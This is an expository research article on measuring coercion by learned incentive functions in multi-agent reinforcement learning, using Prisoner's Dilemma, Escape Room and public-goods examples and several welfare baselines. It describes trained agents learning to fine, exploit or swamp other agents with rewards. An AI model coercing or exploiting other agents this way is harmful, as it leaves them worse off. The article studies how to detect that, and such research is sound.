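# Measuring Coercion in Learned Incentive Functions Against a No-Incentive Baseline

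## How learning agents come to reward and penalize one another

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it becomes more likely to take the actions that brought more reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that sets the probability of each action given what the agent observes. The agent's return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, with a reward t steps ahead discounted by a factor of γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

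Several agents often learn in the same environment, each with its own reward, so one agent's actions affect the rewards the others receive. Some researchers also let agents change one another's rewards directly. An agent can then learn when to reward or penalize another, and so train it much as a human designer would. This may benefit both agents, or it may leave the second worse off than if no agent could reward or penalize any other, which starts to look like coercion. Finding out which has happened requires comparing the outcome with the incentives to some outcome without them.

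The giver is the agent that sends rewards or penalties, and the recipient is an agent whose reward the giver can raise or lower. The giver sends these incentives through a channel. The base game is the environment with its original rewards and no channel.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of this research concerns social dilemmas. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, define these as games in which agents that each optimize their own policy fail to reach the outcome that is best for the group. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs common in this literature (the giver's reward stands first in each cell) it looks like this:

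| | Recipient cooperates | Recipient defects |
|---|---|---|
| Giver cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Giver defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the other cooperates, defecting earns 0 instead of −1, and if the other defects, it earns −2 instead of −3. So two self-interested learners end up defecting and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. When the game is repeated, it must usually also be true that a player earns more from two rounds of mutual cooperation than from exploiting the other in one round and being exploited in the next. This game meets that condition (−2 against −3), so the players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

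Peer incentives are one proposed solution. In the evolutionary models of *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), some players give up part of their own payoff to raise or lower another player's by a fixed amount. A reward increases the total payoff if the recipient gains more than the rewarder gives up. A punishment always reduces the total, because both players lose and no one gains. These models set the size of the incentive in advance, whereas agents trained with reinforcement learning can learn how large to make it and when to use it.

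### Learning to Incentivize Others

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built an agent that learns an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function. The incentive function is a neural network that takes in the agent's own observation and the actions of all the other agents, and outputs one number for each of them, the reward to send. The method is called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO).

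Training runs in a loop. First the agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions. At every step the recipient gets

total reward = environment reward + incentives received,

where environment reward is whatever the base game pays. The recipient cannot turn an incentive down, and its learning algorithm treats the two parts alike. After the episode the recipient updates its policy. If θ stands for the parameters of that policy, the update is

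θ′ = θ + β · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ).

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy assigned to the action it took at step t, Gₜ is the discounted total reward from step t to the end of the episode, and β is the learning rate. The update makes an action more probable in proportion to the total reward that followed it. Gₜ includes the incentives, so changing them changes how the recipient's policy is updated.

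The agents then play a second episode with the updated policies. Let J be the giver's expected environment return in this second episode, and let η be the parameters of its incentive function. The giver adjusts η by following the gradient

dJ/dη = (dθ′/dη) · (dJ/dθ′),

summed over recipients if there are several. The first factor measures how a small change in the incentives would have altered the recipient's update. The second measures how a small change in the recipient's policy would alter the giver's own return. Their product is the direction in which to move the incentives so that the recipient learns whatever pays the giver best. The second episode is necessary because an incentive has no measurable effect on behaviour until the recipient has learned from it. In the ideal version the giver knows the recipient's parameters outright; in a decentralized version it estimates them from the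 recipient's past actions and differentiates through an imagined update.

The giver's full objective also includes a penalty for handing out incentives. It is J minus α times the discounted sum of the absolute sizes of the incentives the giver handed out in the first episode. The penalty applies only to the incentive function, not to the giver's ordinary policy. Too large an α drives all incentives to zero before any agent has learned from them, while setting it to zero allows large incentives that serve no purpose. The researchers nonetheless set α to zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

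The last layer of the incentive network maps each output to a value between 0 and a maximum, so an LIO agent in its published form can reward other agents but cannot penalize them. Yang and colleagues set the maximum at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at 2 in their other environments, high enough to outweigh any penalty or missed opportunity that comes from cooperating.

### Penalties as ordinary actions

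A simpler design makes the incentive one of the actions an agent can choose. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), agents in a public-goods game can cooperate, defect, stay out, or take a fourth action that both contributes to the common pool and punishes. Yang and colleagues gave some of their comparison agents a similar "give-reward" action, which sent a fixed reward and deducted the same amount from the sender.

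Standard reinforcement learning works poorly for actions that reward or penalize other agents. It credits an action with the rewards that follow within the same episode, but a payment or fine changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates over many episodes, so the eventual benefit is not credited to the action that caused it. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) report the same weakness for penalties in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, where independent learners with an added punishment action often failed to reach cooperation.

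The difference also affects measurement, because an experimenter can set a separate incentive function to zero without changing the giver's policy. When punishing is an action within the policy, removing it shifts its probability to other actions, so the giver's ordinary behaviour changes too. In the public-goods example, removing it would also take away a contribution to the pool.

### What the giver's objective leaves out

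LIO's incentive function is trained to maximize the giver's own environment return minus the cost of giving. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) breaks the objective down into the same two terms. Neither term includes the recipient's reward, which affects the calculation only through the recipient's update, which the giver's algorithm must predict in order to steer the recipient. Two incentive functions that produce the same behaviour at the same cost therefore score the same, even if one leaves the recipient with much less reward.

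The design gives the recipient only limited protection. The cost term protects the giver's budget and, if anything, pushes rewards down to the smallest amount that still works. The floor at zero does more for the recipient because it rules out fines. But the floor is set by the network's last layer, and a designer who wants an agent that can punish only has to widen that layer's output range. Nothing in the gradient would then keep the incentives from going negative.

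Punishment designs have a related gap. The method of Tang and colleagues includes a module that learns to recognize defection. It is trained on the punisher's own reward, so an action counts as a more severe defection the more it hurts the punisher. This works as intended in games where hurting the punisher also hurts the group, but the module cannot distinguish those games from ones in which the punished agent was only refusing to take a loss.

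A giver's objective need not leave out the recipient's loss. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a central designer by much the same gradient method, but with social welfare as its objective, so a recipient's loss counts against the designer, though gains elsewhere can outweigh it. The self-interested agents in the 2020 paper maximize their individual rewards, with no such term for the recipient's loss, and Yang and colleagues call it an open question how to prevent one agent from exploiting others through the incentive function.

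*PIMbot* (2023), a study of robots that learn with incentives, describes one form of the misuse, in which an adversarial agent sends another agent a large constant reward. The constant is so much larger than the rest of the recipient's reward that the total is high but barely reflects how well the recipient is doing in the base game.

### When the recipient gives in

How large must an incentive be to change what the recipient does? In the Prisoner's Dilemma the answer is exact. Let c be the incentive for cooperating and d the incentive for defecting, with a fine counted as a negative number. If the giver cooperates, the recipient chooses between −1 + c and 0 + d. If the giver defects, the choice is between −3 + c and −2 + d. Either way cooperation pays more exactly when

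c − d > 1.

The giver's own move doesn't affect this condition, because defecting earns the recipient 1 extra in both rows of the table. The same condition determines the direction of learning. If the recipient cooperates with probability θ, the slope of its expected total reward with respect to θ is c − d − 1, up to a positive constant, so each update makes cooperation more likely when c − d is greater than 1 and less likely when it is less than 1.

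The giver gains 2 whenever the recipient switches from defecting to cooperating, going from −3 to −1 if the giver cooperates and from −2 to 0 if it defects. Its gradient therefore pushes c up and d down at equal rates. In LIO, d cannot fall below zero, but without that floor it would become negative, which amounts to a fine.

The cost term would not stop it either. If α is above zero and fines cost the giver as much as payments of the same size, the expected charge per round is proportional to θc + (1 − θ)|d|. The giver is charged for a payment every time the recipient complies, but for a fine only when it does not. As θ approaches 1, the expected cost of the fine approaches zero, so a giver free to choose between the two has reason to prefer the fine.

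In ordinary language, the two instruments are called threats and offers. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply with a demand, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. It defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Philosophers have long disputed what "worse off" should be measured against. A learning agent finds out the terms without hearing a proposal, by trying an action and seeing its total reward rise or fall.

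In two small numerical examples, the giver defects because the recipient sends no incentives back and defecting still earns the giver 1 more than cooperating.

In the fine case, the giver fines the recipient 1.5 for defecting and pays nothing for cooperating, so c = 0 and d = −1.5. In the payment case, the giver pays the recipient 1.2 for cooperating and does nothing if it defects, so c = 1.2 and d = 0. The recipient then faces these total rewards:

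| | Gap, c − d | If it cooperates | If it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Fine case | 1.5 | −3 | −3.5 |
| Payment case | 1.2 | −1.8 | −2 |

In both cases the recipient cooperates because doing so is modestly better for it, by 0.5 under the fine and 0.2 under the payment. The giver then earns 0 from the base game, compared with −2 under mutual defection. If the giver funds the payment itself, it ends up with −1.2, which is still better than −2. Once the recipient has learned to comply, the giver loses nothing under the fine because there is no defection to punish.

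The payment case lies within LIO's published range, and its pattern of play matches what Yang and colleagues observed when they paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner. The fine case needs an incentive function that can go below zero. The fine must also be reliable, because a recipient that went unpunished for half its defections would face an average fine of 0.75 and would keep defecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the ability to make credible commitments, a natural remedy for distrust between agents, may also make threats credible and so facilitate extortion. A trained incentive function that responds the same way every time is such a commitment.

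### The state of measurement

As of 2026, six years after LIO, there is no agreed measure of when a learned incentive function harms its recipients. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that research on AI risk had given coercion by algorithms less attention than manipulation, and they named cooperative AI, where punishment strategies are common, as an area where coercion might cause trouble. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, knew of no earlier study specifically of coercion between AI agents. Their own study of language-model agents scores coercion by whether the target's decisions change, without considering the target's welfare. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) gives a formal account of coercion, but in terms of what a person values and is able to do or be. It is not obvious what the equivalent would be for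 an agent whose only stake is a stream of rewards.

Some incentive research measures how agents influence one another. *PIMAEX* (2025) combines several measures of influence into a single reward, including how far one agent shifts another's policy and how much it affects the value the other can expect. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) comes closer to measuring coercion, since its agents keep a running balance of how much others have raised or lowered their expected return relative to a baseline estimate, and reciprocate. But both papers use these quantities as training signals, and neither uses them to judge whether a finished incentive function left its recipient better or worse off.

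Studies of peer incentives usually report a total across agents. Altmann and colleagues measure cooperation by adding up all agents' rewards, and Tang and colleagues plot the collective environment reward. Both are sensible measures of whether a group has escaped a dilemma. In the fine case, however, the total rises from −4 under mutual defection to −3, even though the recipient's own reward falls from −2 to −3.

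## Deciding what counts as the recipient's welfare

An experimenter needs a measure of the recipient's welfare before judging whether an incentive function harms the recipient. The two candidates are the recipient's environment reward and its total reward, which also counts incentives and penalties. The table gives both for the two worked cases. For now, the baseline is mutual defection, the outcome without incentives.

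| | Environment reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| No incentives, both defect | −2 | −2 |
| Fine case, recipient cooperates | −3 | −3 |
| Payment case, recipient cooperates | −3 | −1.8 |

The fine lowers the recipient's environment reward by 1 and its total reward by the same amount, since a recipient that complies is never fined. The payment of 1.2 lowers its environment reward by 1 but raises its total reward by 0.2. Both agents behave the same way under the fine and the payment. Whether the payment harms the recipient depends on whether the 1.2 is something the recipient now has or only a number that steered its learning.

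The same thing happens with any other effective payment. Suppose the defecting giver pays p for cooperation, where p must be greater than 1 to change the recipient's behaviour. The recipient's total reward is then −3 + p, which is always an improvement, by p − 1, while its environment reward is −3 for every p. So in this game the choice of measure determines the verdict on every effective payment before anyone runs an experiment.

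### Two experiments with a paid recipient

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment close to the payment case. They trained one LIO agent on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an ordinary learner that could receive rewards but not send them. The learner came to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, and their joint reward settled near −3, the sum of the base-game payoffs (0 for the LIO agent and −3 for the learner). The learner's environment reward was therefore about 1 lower than under mutual defection.

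The joint figure appears to exclude the incentives. Giving them did not reduce the giver's reward in this game, so including them would have raised the sum above −3. The results do not include the recipient's own total reward. That total was higher than −2 if the incentives stayed above the threshold of 1, and it would have been 0 at LIO's maximum incentive of 3.

Their second asymmetric experiment is more informative. In a two-player version of the game Escape Room, the giver earns 10 by leaving through a door that opens only if the recipient pulls a lever. The recipient loses 1 by moving to the lever and can't earn a positive reward in the base game. Without incentives, its best policy is to stay where it is and get 0, and it learned to do so when both agents were ordinary learners. When an LIO agent took the giver's place, the recipient learned to pull the lever, and the pair's combined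 return came close to the maximum of 9. But the recipient's average reward, including incentives, was below 0.

Yang and colleagues explain that the giver did not have to keep paying more than 1. Once the recipient had learned to favour the lever and was exploring less at random, it might not go back to staying put even when the payments no longer covered the cost. A recipient that didn't go back was worse off on both measures than it would have been with no incentives. The p − 1 result does not cover this case, because it assumes that the payment still makes compliance worthwhile.

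### Reasons for each measure

The argument for using total reward is that it is what the recipient is trying to maximize. LIO's recipients learn from total reward, and *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) likewise defines an agent's return as what it earns from the environment plus what its peers give it. If the payment is a real wage, a welfare measure that leaves it out counts the burden of the work but not the compensation for it.

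Unlike environment reward, total reward also reflects fines. If the recipient in the fine case keeps defecting and pays 1.5 every round, its environment reward is −2, the same as without the fine, but its total reward is −3.5.

Many incentives in this literature, however, are unlike wages. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that earlier work on gifting treats gifts only as reward signals, not as transfers of resources an agent needs for its task. In LIO's Prisoner's Dilemma, the recipient has nothing to spend the incentive on.

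Total reward also includes the incentives that the giver sets, so a giver could make itself look less coercive by sending larger ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that work on misuse of the incentive function should draw on research into reward tampering, where an agent obtains reward by interfering with the process that produces it.

The constant reward in *PIMbot* is an extreme example. In a simulated Escape Room for robots, the adversary sent the others a reward of 50 each time, although the most any action could earn from the environment was 10. Across 10 runs, the robots completed the task some of the time in roughly the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, and then their success rate dropped sharply. According to the paper, the constant reward swamps the difference between good and bad actions, so the policies stop changing.

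The rules of the game may also have contributed. In Yang and colleagues' version, an episode ends when an agent leaves through the door, or after five steps if none does. If the robots played by the same rule, a robot that left on the first step would gain 10 and lose four more rewards of 50.

It is hard to see what the 50 was worth to these robots, since it cost the adversary nothing and bought them nothing.

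The same study also weakens the argument that a recipient's welfare is whatever it maximizes. One robot ignored all incoming incentives and learned from environment reward alone, while still sending incentives to others. It consistently earned more than its partners. The group also reached the best joint outcome sooner than with standard LIO, after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two robots and after 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four. The designer chooses whether an agent's objective includes incentives, and training an agent on a signal doesn't make that signal valuable to it.

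### A rule for choosing

A reasonable test is whether the recipient, or its owner, could still use the incentive after training stops. If they could, as with money, energy or computing time, total reward is the right measure, but if the incentive exists only as a number in the recipient's learning update, environment reward is the right one.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study contracts in which agents share their rewards. They state that treating these transfers as real requires transferable utility, meaning a common currency that all the players value equally. They also criticize methods that add rewards to an agent's objective without explaining where the rewards come from.

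Whether the giver loses what it sends is only a clue to whether a gift counts towards the recipient's welfare. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, an agent that sends a gift loses the same amount. Under the fixed-budget rule, it gives from an allowance it cannot keep. The third rule refills the allowance as the agent collects rewards from the environment. Both kinds of budget add new reward to the system, yet Lupu and Precup liken the fixed budget to a government subsidy, which is real to the company that receives it. The zero-sum and fixed-budget rules are both still in use, for instance in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026).

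Nothing in a simulation is literally money, so whether incentives count towards the recipient's welfare has to depend on what the simulation represents. The experimenter should decide this before seeing the results and apply the decision to payments and fines alike. Counting fines as harm while dismissing payments as signals would bias the result towards finding coercion. In Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma the payments were signals, so the recipient lost 1.

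Some incentives fall in between, such as credits that the recipient can spend on only a few things. They can enter with a weight w between 0 and 1:

welfare = environment reward + w · (incentives received − penalties suffered).

In the payment case the recipient's welfare is −3 + 1.2w, so the payment leaves the recipient better off than −2 only if w is greater than about 0.83, meaning that the recipient values the incentive at more than 83% of its face value. For a payment p the break-even weight is 1/p, so a payment of 3 would need a weight of only a third. Reporting the break-even weight shows readers who disagree about the status of the incentive how much their disagreement matters.

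### Why group return cannot stand in for welfare

The group return that most studies report cannot serve as a measure of the recipient's welfare, because the two can move in opposite directions, as in the fine case. This also happened with trained agents in the asymmetric Escape Room, where the pair came close to the highest possible return while the recipient got less than it would have by doing nothing.

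A group's total reward does not change when an incentive only moves reward from one agent to another. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien designed a game with such incentives in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (2021). At each step, an agent chooses its ordinary action and can also name an action for which to penalize its partner. If the partner takes that action, it loses a fixed amount of reward and the punisher gains the same amount. The transfer gives agents a reason to punish, which they might otherwise leave to others. Because each loss is matched by an equal gain, the total does not show how much one agent extracts from another.

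Schmid and colleagues first tested the mechanism in three two-player games, with agents that learned independently and kept a table of estimated action values. A penalty of 2 worked best in all three games. The effect was largest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents consistently reached mutual cooperation after about 500 steps. Without penalties, some runs ended in mutual defection.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Suppose both players cooperate, but only one penalizes the other for cooperating. The player who imposes the penalty gets 3 and the other gets −1. The sum is 2, the highest possible, although the penalized player is worse off than under mutual defection. This outcome may not last, because the penalized player could escape the penalty by defecting, but the group's return would look perfect until then.

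In the larger experiments, 32, 64 or 128 agents played a public-goods game, in which cooperators pay into a pool that everyone shares. At each step the mechanism matched agents at random, and partners could penalize each other. More than 90% of agents cooperated at all three group sizes when penalties were available, but cooperation was low and unstable without them. Larger penalties increased cooperation and overall reward.

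The overall reward does not show which agents gained or lost from the fines, but the counts of actions allow a rough estimate. With 64 agents and a penalty of 160, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and punishing defectors, about 10 cooperated and punished other cooperators, and about 4 defected and punished cooperators. If each agent kept its role and met the others at random, each of the 50 would lose about 36 per step in fines and collect about 10 from defectors, a net loss of about 25. Each of the 10 would gain about 117, and each of the 4 defectors about 25. These gains and losses sum to zero, so the overall reward is what it would have been if the same agents had acted the same way without fining anyone. If agents swapped roles over time, the gains and losses would even out somewhat.

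Schmid and colleagues report overall or average reward, the share of agents cooperating, and how often agents chose each action and successfully imposed penalties. They do not report individual agents' rewards or how much each agent lost to fines. Their closest evidence comes from an experiment with 16 agents that varied how many could penalize others and included a setting in which none could. Late in training, agents with this power earned more than those without it, regardless of how many had it. Agents without the power could be fined but could not fine others, so comparing their rewards with those in the no-penalty setting could have been used to measure recipients' welfare. The researchers instead used the experiment to show that an agent gains by using penalties when it can.

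Positive incentives can cancel out in the same way. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward among itself and the others, and the group's overall reward stays constant by design.

Tang and colleagues call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that a punisher gains by punishing someone, although civil damages work much like this. In their method, the punisher loses as much reward as the punished agent, so a fine reduces the group's total reward. Their agents learn from rewards that include these losses, but their plots of collective environment reward exclude them. If a punisher fined its partner every round without changing the partner's behaviour, the curve would be the same as if it had never fined. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* varies the punisher's and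 the punished player's losses separately and counts both in welfare, which avoids this problem.

Adding rewards across agents also assumes their units are comparable. If a designer triples every reward an agent receives from the environment, the agent's preferences among outcomes in the base game stay the same, but its weight in the group total triples. Willis and colleagues discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma with this kind of scaling, which makes it unclear what division would be fair. Comparing a recipient with itself under two conditions avoids the problem.

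### Time and the number of recipients

The experimenter also has to decide how far ahead to count the recipient's rewards. Yang and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, and Schmid and colleagues with 0.9. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 60% of its value at 0.99 and about 0.5% at 0.9. The choice of discount factor can therefore change the sign of an incentive's effect on welfare when the incentive lowers the recipient's reward now and raises it later.

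In Harvest, the environment Lupu and Precup used, ten agents collect apples that regrow only where some remain, so an agent that holds back loses apples at first and may gain them later. Lupu and Precup measured returns without discounting, over episodes of 1,000 steps. Undiscounted returns are usually safer for measuring welfare, because designers often set the discount factor to make learning stable rather than to express how much the agent should care about the future.

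A related choice is whether to measure welfare during learning or only afterwards. In the example with the fine, a recipient that cooperates with probability θ has an expected total reward of −3.5 + 0.5θ. Compared with mutual defection, it loses 1.5 if it never cooperates and 1 if it always does. Measuring only the trained policies would miss the fines the recipient paid while learning to comply.

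Early in training in Harvest, agents using zero-sum gifts had very unequal returns because they gave away more than they collected. Yet they also avoided a collapse in returns that the other groups suffered between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. By the end, gifting had almost stopped, and all the groups had similar returns and similar equality, so a comparison of the final policies would not have shown the early inequality or the benefit. In Escape Room, by contrast, the giver could reward the recipient well at first and less once the habit had formed.

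If the agents learn only in simulation and nothing real changes hands there, the recipient's welfare at the end of training matters most. If they keep learning while deployed, losses during learning are real and belong in the total. Reporting welfare throughout training, as well as at the end, covers both cases.

With several recipients, the experimenter must also decide how to combine their results. Willis and colleagues measure social welfare as the sum of rewards, but they also consider the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, under which a group's welfare is that of its worst-off member. In the fine case, the sum rises but the lowest reward falls, so welfare improves by the first measure and declines by the second. They note that the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer fits their definition of a social dilemma under maximin, because cooperation can make the group worse off by that standard.

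The worst-off recipient may not be the one the incentives harmed most. Suppose one recipient's reward falls from 10 to 6 while another's stays at 2. The lowest reward hasn't changed, but the first recipient has lost 4. A study of coercion should therefore compute the welfare effect for each recipient and report the largest loss alongside the average.

A measure of equality cannot replace a measure of the recipients' welfare. Lupu and Precup use 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means equal returns. A giver that harmed every recipient equally could leave them with a perfect score. The formula also divides by the sum of returns, so it gives misleading scores when that sum is negative. For example, payoffs of 0 and −3 score 1.5, which is higher than the score for perfect equality.

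## Choosing the no-incentive baseline

So far the outcome without incentives has been mutual defection, which gives the recipient −2. An experimenter could reasonably choose several other outcomes instead, and the choice can turn a loss into a gain. The welfare effect of an incentive function is

welfare effect = recipient's welfare with the incentives − recipient's welfare under the baseline,

so a negative number means that the incentives left the recipient worse off. In the fine case the first term is −3 whatever the baseline, so any difference in the result comes from the second.

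### Turning the channel off

Removing the incentive channel is the most direct way to find out what the incentives did. But learned behaviour can outlast the incentives that produced it, so the result depends on which agents are allowed to adapt.

The retrained baseline is what the recipient earns when all the agents learn from the start without the incentive channel, in the same environment and with the same learning algorithms. It shows what the recipient would have earned if no agent had ever been able to send incentives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents learn to defect, so the recipient gets −2.

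For the frozen switch-off, the experimenter takes the agents that trained with the channel, sets every incentive to zero and lets them play on without further learning. This shows what would happen to the recipient just after the channel failed. In the example with the fine, the giver keeps defecting and the recipient keeps cooperating, so the recipient gets −3.

The experimenter can also turn the incentive channel off, hold the giver's policy fixed, and let the recipient keep learning. This shows how well the recipient could do against the giver's present behaviour without incentives. If the giver always defects, the recipient learns to defect and gets −2.

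The theory of causal games draws the same distinction. A causal game is a diagram of cause and effect whose variables include agents' decisions and payoffs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) built the framework to answer causal questions about agents that may change their strategies when the game changes. The framework separates two kinds of intervention, which *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents select their policies, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention happens afterwards, so the agents cannot adapt even if their policies no longer make sense. The retrained baseline is a pre-policy intervention, and the frozen switch-off is a post-policy one.

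Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, point out that earlier work assumed either that every agent knew about an intervention or that none did. They extend the theory so that each agent can respond to whichever changes it knows about, which covers the case where only the recipient adapts. They also prove that any intervention can be built from four operations: fixing a variable, fixing the rule that governs a variable, adding a variable and removing one. To let only the recipient adapt, the experimenter uses the first two, fixing the incentives at zero and fixing the giver's decision rule.

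The theory assumes that agents choose their policies by a stated principle, usually playing a best response to one another. Trained agents have whatever policies their learning algorithms produced, so an experimenter usually has to run the baseline to find out what it is.

### Baselines that do not switch anything off

The refusal baseline leaves the incentive channel on. The giver behaves as trained and the recipient declines to comply, so in the fine case the recipient defects, pays 1.5 and gets −3.5. This baseline shows whether the recipient does better by complying while the incentives are in force. Because the incentives still apply, the baseline's value depends on whether they count toward the recipient's welfare. If the fine is only a number in a learning update, it doesn't reduce the recipient's welfare and the baseline is −2.

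The recipient's security level is the most it can guarantee itself in the base game, whatever the giver does:

security level = max over the recipient's policies of (min over the giver's policies of the recipient's environment reward).

A recipient that cooperates may get −3, while one that defects gets at least −2. Mixing the two doesn't help, because cooperating with probability p guarantees only −2 − p. The security level is therefore −2. Comparing the recipient's payoff with this level shows whether it still gets at least what it could have guaranteed itself against any opponent.

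An experimenter could also remove the giver altogether, to test whether the recipient would be better off without it. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no payoffs for a single player, so this baseline is undefined there unless another player replaces the giver. The recipient gets −2 if the replacement is an ordinary learner, and can get 0 by defecting if the replacement always cooperates. The baseline is defined in the two-player Escape Room, where a recipient on its own can stay where it is and get 0.

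Mutual cooperation, which gives each player −1, can serve as a standard of fairness. Comparing the recipient's payoff with −1 shows how far it falls short of an equal share in the best joint outcome. This comparison does not show what would have happened without incentives, because self-interested learners do not reach mutual cooperation on their own in this game.

If the recipient's welfare includes fines, the fine case comes out like this:

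| Baseline | What happens | Recipient's welfare | Effect of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained baseline | Both defect | −2 | −1 |
| Frozen switch-off | Giver defects, recipient still cooperates | −3 | 0 |
| Channel off, only the recipient adapts | Both defect | −2 | −1 |
| Refusal baseline | Both defect, recipient pays the fine | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Security level | Recipient defects, giver does its worst | −2 | −1 |
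| Giver absent | The game needs two players | undefined | undefined |
| Mutual cooperation | Both cooperate | −1 | −2 |

### Why the frozen switch-off misses a successful threat

The fine leaves the recipient 1 per round worse off than mutual defection would. But by the end of training the recipient never defects and never pays the fine, so setting it to zero changes nothing. The threat still affects the recipient's behavior through its policy parameters, which the frozen switch-off doesn't change.

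This can be made exact. Assume that the recipient does not observe incentives before it acts, so they can change its behaviour only through learning. Both agents then act in the same way just after the switch-off as before it, and the measured effect is simply the average incentive the recipient was receiving. If it cooperates with probability θ, that average is

θc + (1 − θ)d,

with c and d again the incentives for cooperating and defecting. In the fine case this comes to −1.5(1 − θ). The effect against the retrained baseline is −1.5 + 0.5θ.

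| How often the recipient cooperates | Effect against frozen switch-off | Effect against retrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Half the time | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| 90% of the time | −0.15 | −1.05 |
| Always | 0 | −1 |

The two baselines agree when the threat fails and the recipient pays the fine every round. Otherwise they differ by exactly θ, because each time the recipient cooperates, it gives up the payoff of 1 it would have earned by defecting. The frozen switch-off includes the fines but not what the recipient gives up to avoid them, so it detects less harm when the threat works better.

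If welfare excludes incentives, the frozen switch-off gives zero for every incentive function, however large, because neither agent's behaviour changes. If welfare includes payments, the frozen switch-off overstates how much they benefit the recipient. In the payment case, it gives the recipient's gain as the full 1.2, although the recipient is only 0.2 better off than under mutual defection.

Letting the recipient learn again after the incentive is switched off corrects this, if the recipient explores enough. A recipient that defects once in a thousand rounds will take a long time to discover that the fine is gone. Yang and colleagues suspected the same kind of inertia in the asymmetric Escape Room.

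### Why the other results differ

Letting only the recipient adapt gives the same result as retraining everyone, −1, but only because this giver defects with or without the channel. Agents that remember earlier rounds might instead learn, without a channel, to keep each other cooperating by answering defection with defection. The recipient's return in the retrained baseline would then be −1, so the fine lowers its return by 2. If the giver's policy stays fixed at defection, an adapting recipient still gets only −2, which implies a loss of only 1. The fixed-giver baseline leaves out the other 1, which the recipient lost because the channel changed the giver's behaviour.

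The refusal baseline gives +0.5, and it would give a positive result for any incentive that works, because complying earns c − d − 1 more than refusing and the recipient learns to comply only when that difference is above zero. Raising the fine from 1.5 to 10 would raise the apparent benefit from 0.5 to 9, but the recipient would still get −3.

The refusal comparison measures pressure, which Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, makes one condition of coercion. On his account, a person who gives in has acted under coercion only if complying is considerably better for them than refusing and suffering the consequence. He doubts that anyone can say precisely how much better. Someone who pays $199 to stop a stranger from throwing ink on a $200 blazer comes out $1 ahead, and Zimmerman has no clear intuition about such cases. The case of a highwayman who demands money on pain of death is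 easy because the gap between complying and refusing is enormous.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the security level matches the retrained baseline because defecting is both the recipient's safest policy and the one it learns. The two need not match in other games. If the giver had another action that left both players with −10 whatever the recipient did, a self-interested giver would never use it, so the retrained baseline would stay at −2. But the security level would drop to −10, and the fine would seem to benefit the recipient by 7. When one agent can do great damage in the base game, almost no incentive will look coercive compared with the security level. However, the security level depends only on the payoffs, so in a small game the experimenter can calculate it without training any agents.

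Removing the giver changes more than the incentives. In the apple-picking game Harvest, a recipient might do better without the giver simply because one fewer agent would be picking apples.

Compared with mutual cooperation, the recipient in the fine case loses 2, but the fine accounts for only half of that loss because the recipient would have been 1 short even without the incentive channel. Mutual cooperation is also hard to apply as a standard in games with unequal roles. In the two-player Escape Room, full cooperation gives 10 to the agent at the door and −1 to the agent at the lever, which is hardly fair unless the agent at the door shares its reward.

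### Nozick and the expected course of events

Philosophers face the same choice when they try to separate threats from offers. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces the need for a baseline to theories that focus on how coercion affects the person under pressure. If coercion makes that person worse off, the theory must specify the situation used for comparison. A measure of the recipient's welfare also focuses on this effect, so it needs a baseline too.

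Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) set the terms of the modern debate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, P coerces Q when P credibly tells Q that an action will bring a consequence that makes the action less attractive than refraining, and Q refrains partly for that reason. An ordinary offer can have the same structure. To tell the two apart, the encyclopedia compares the option Q likes less with what would normally happen. A robber is making a threat because a passer-by who refuses gets hurt, which does not normally happen, whereas a salesman is making an offer because a customer who declines a holiday package goes without one, as usual.

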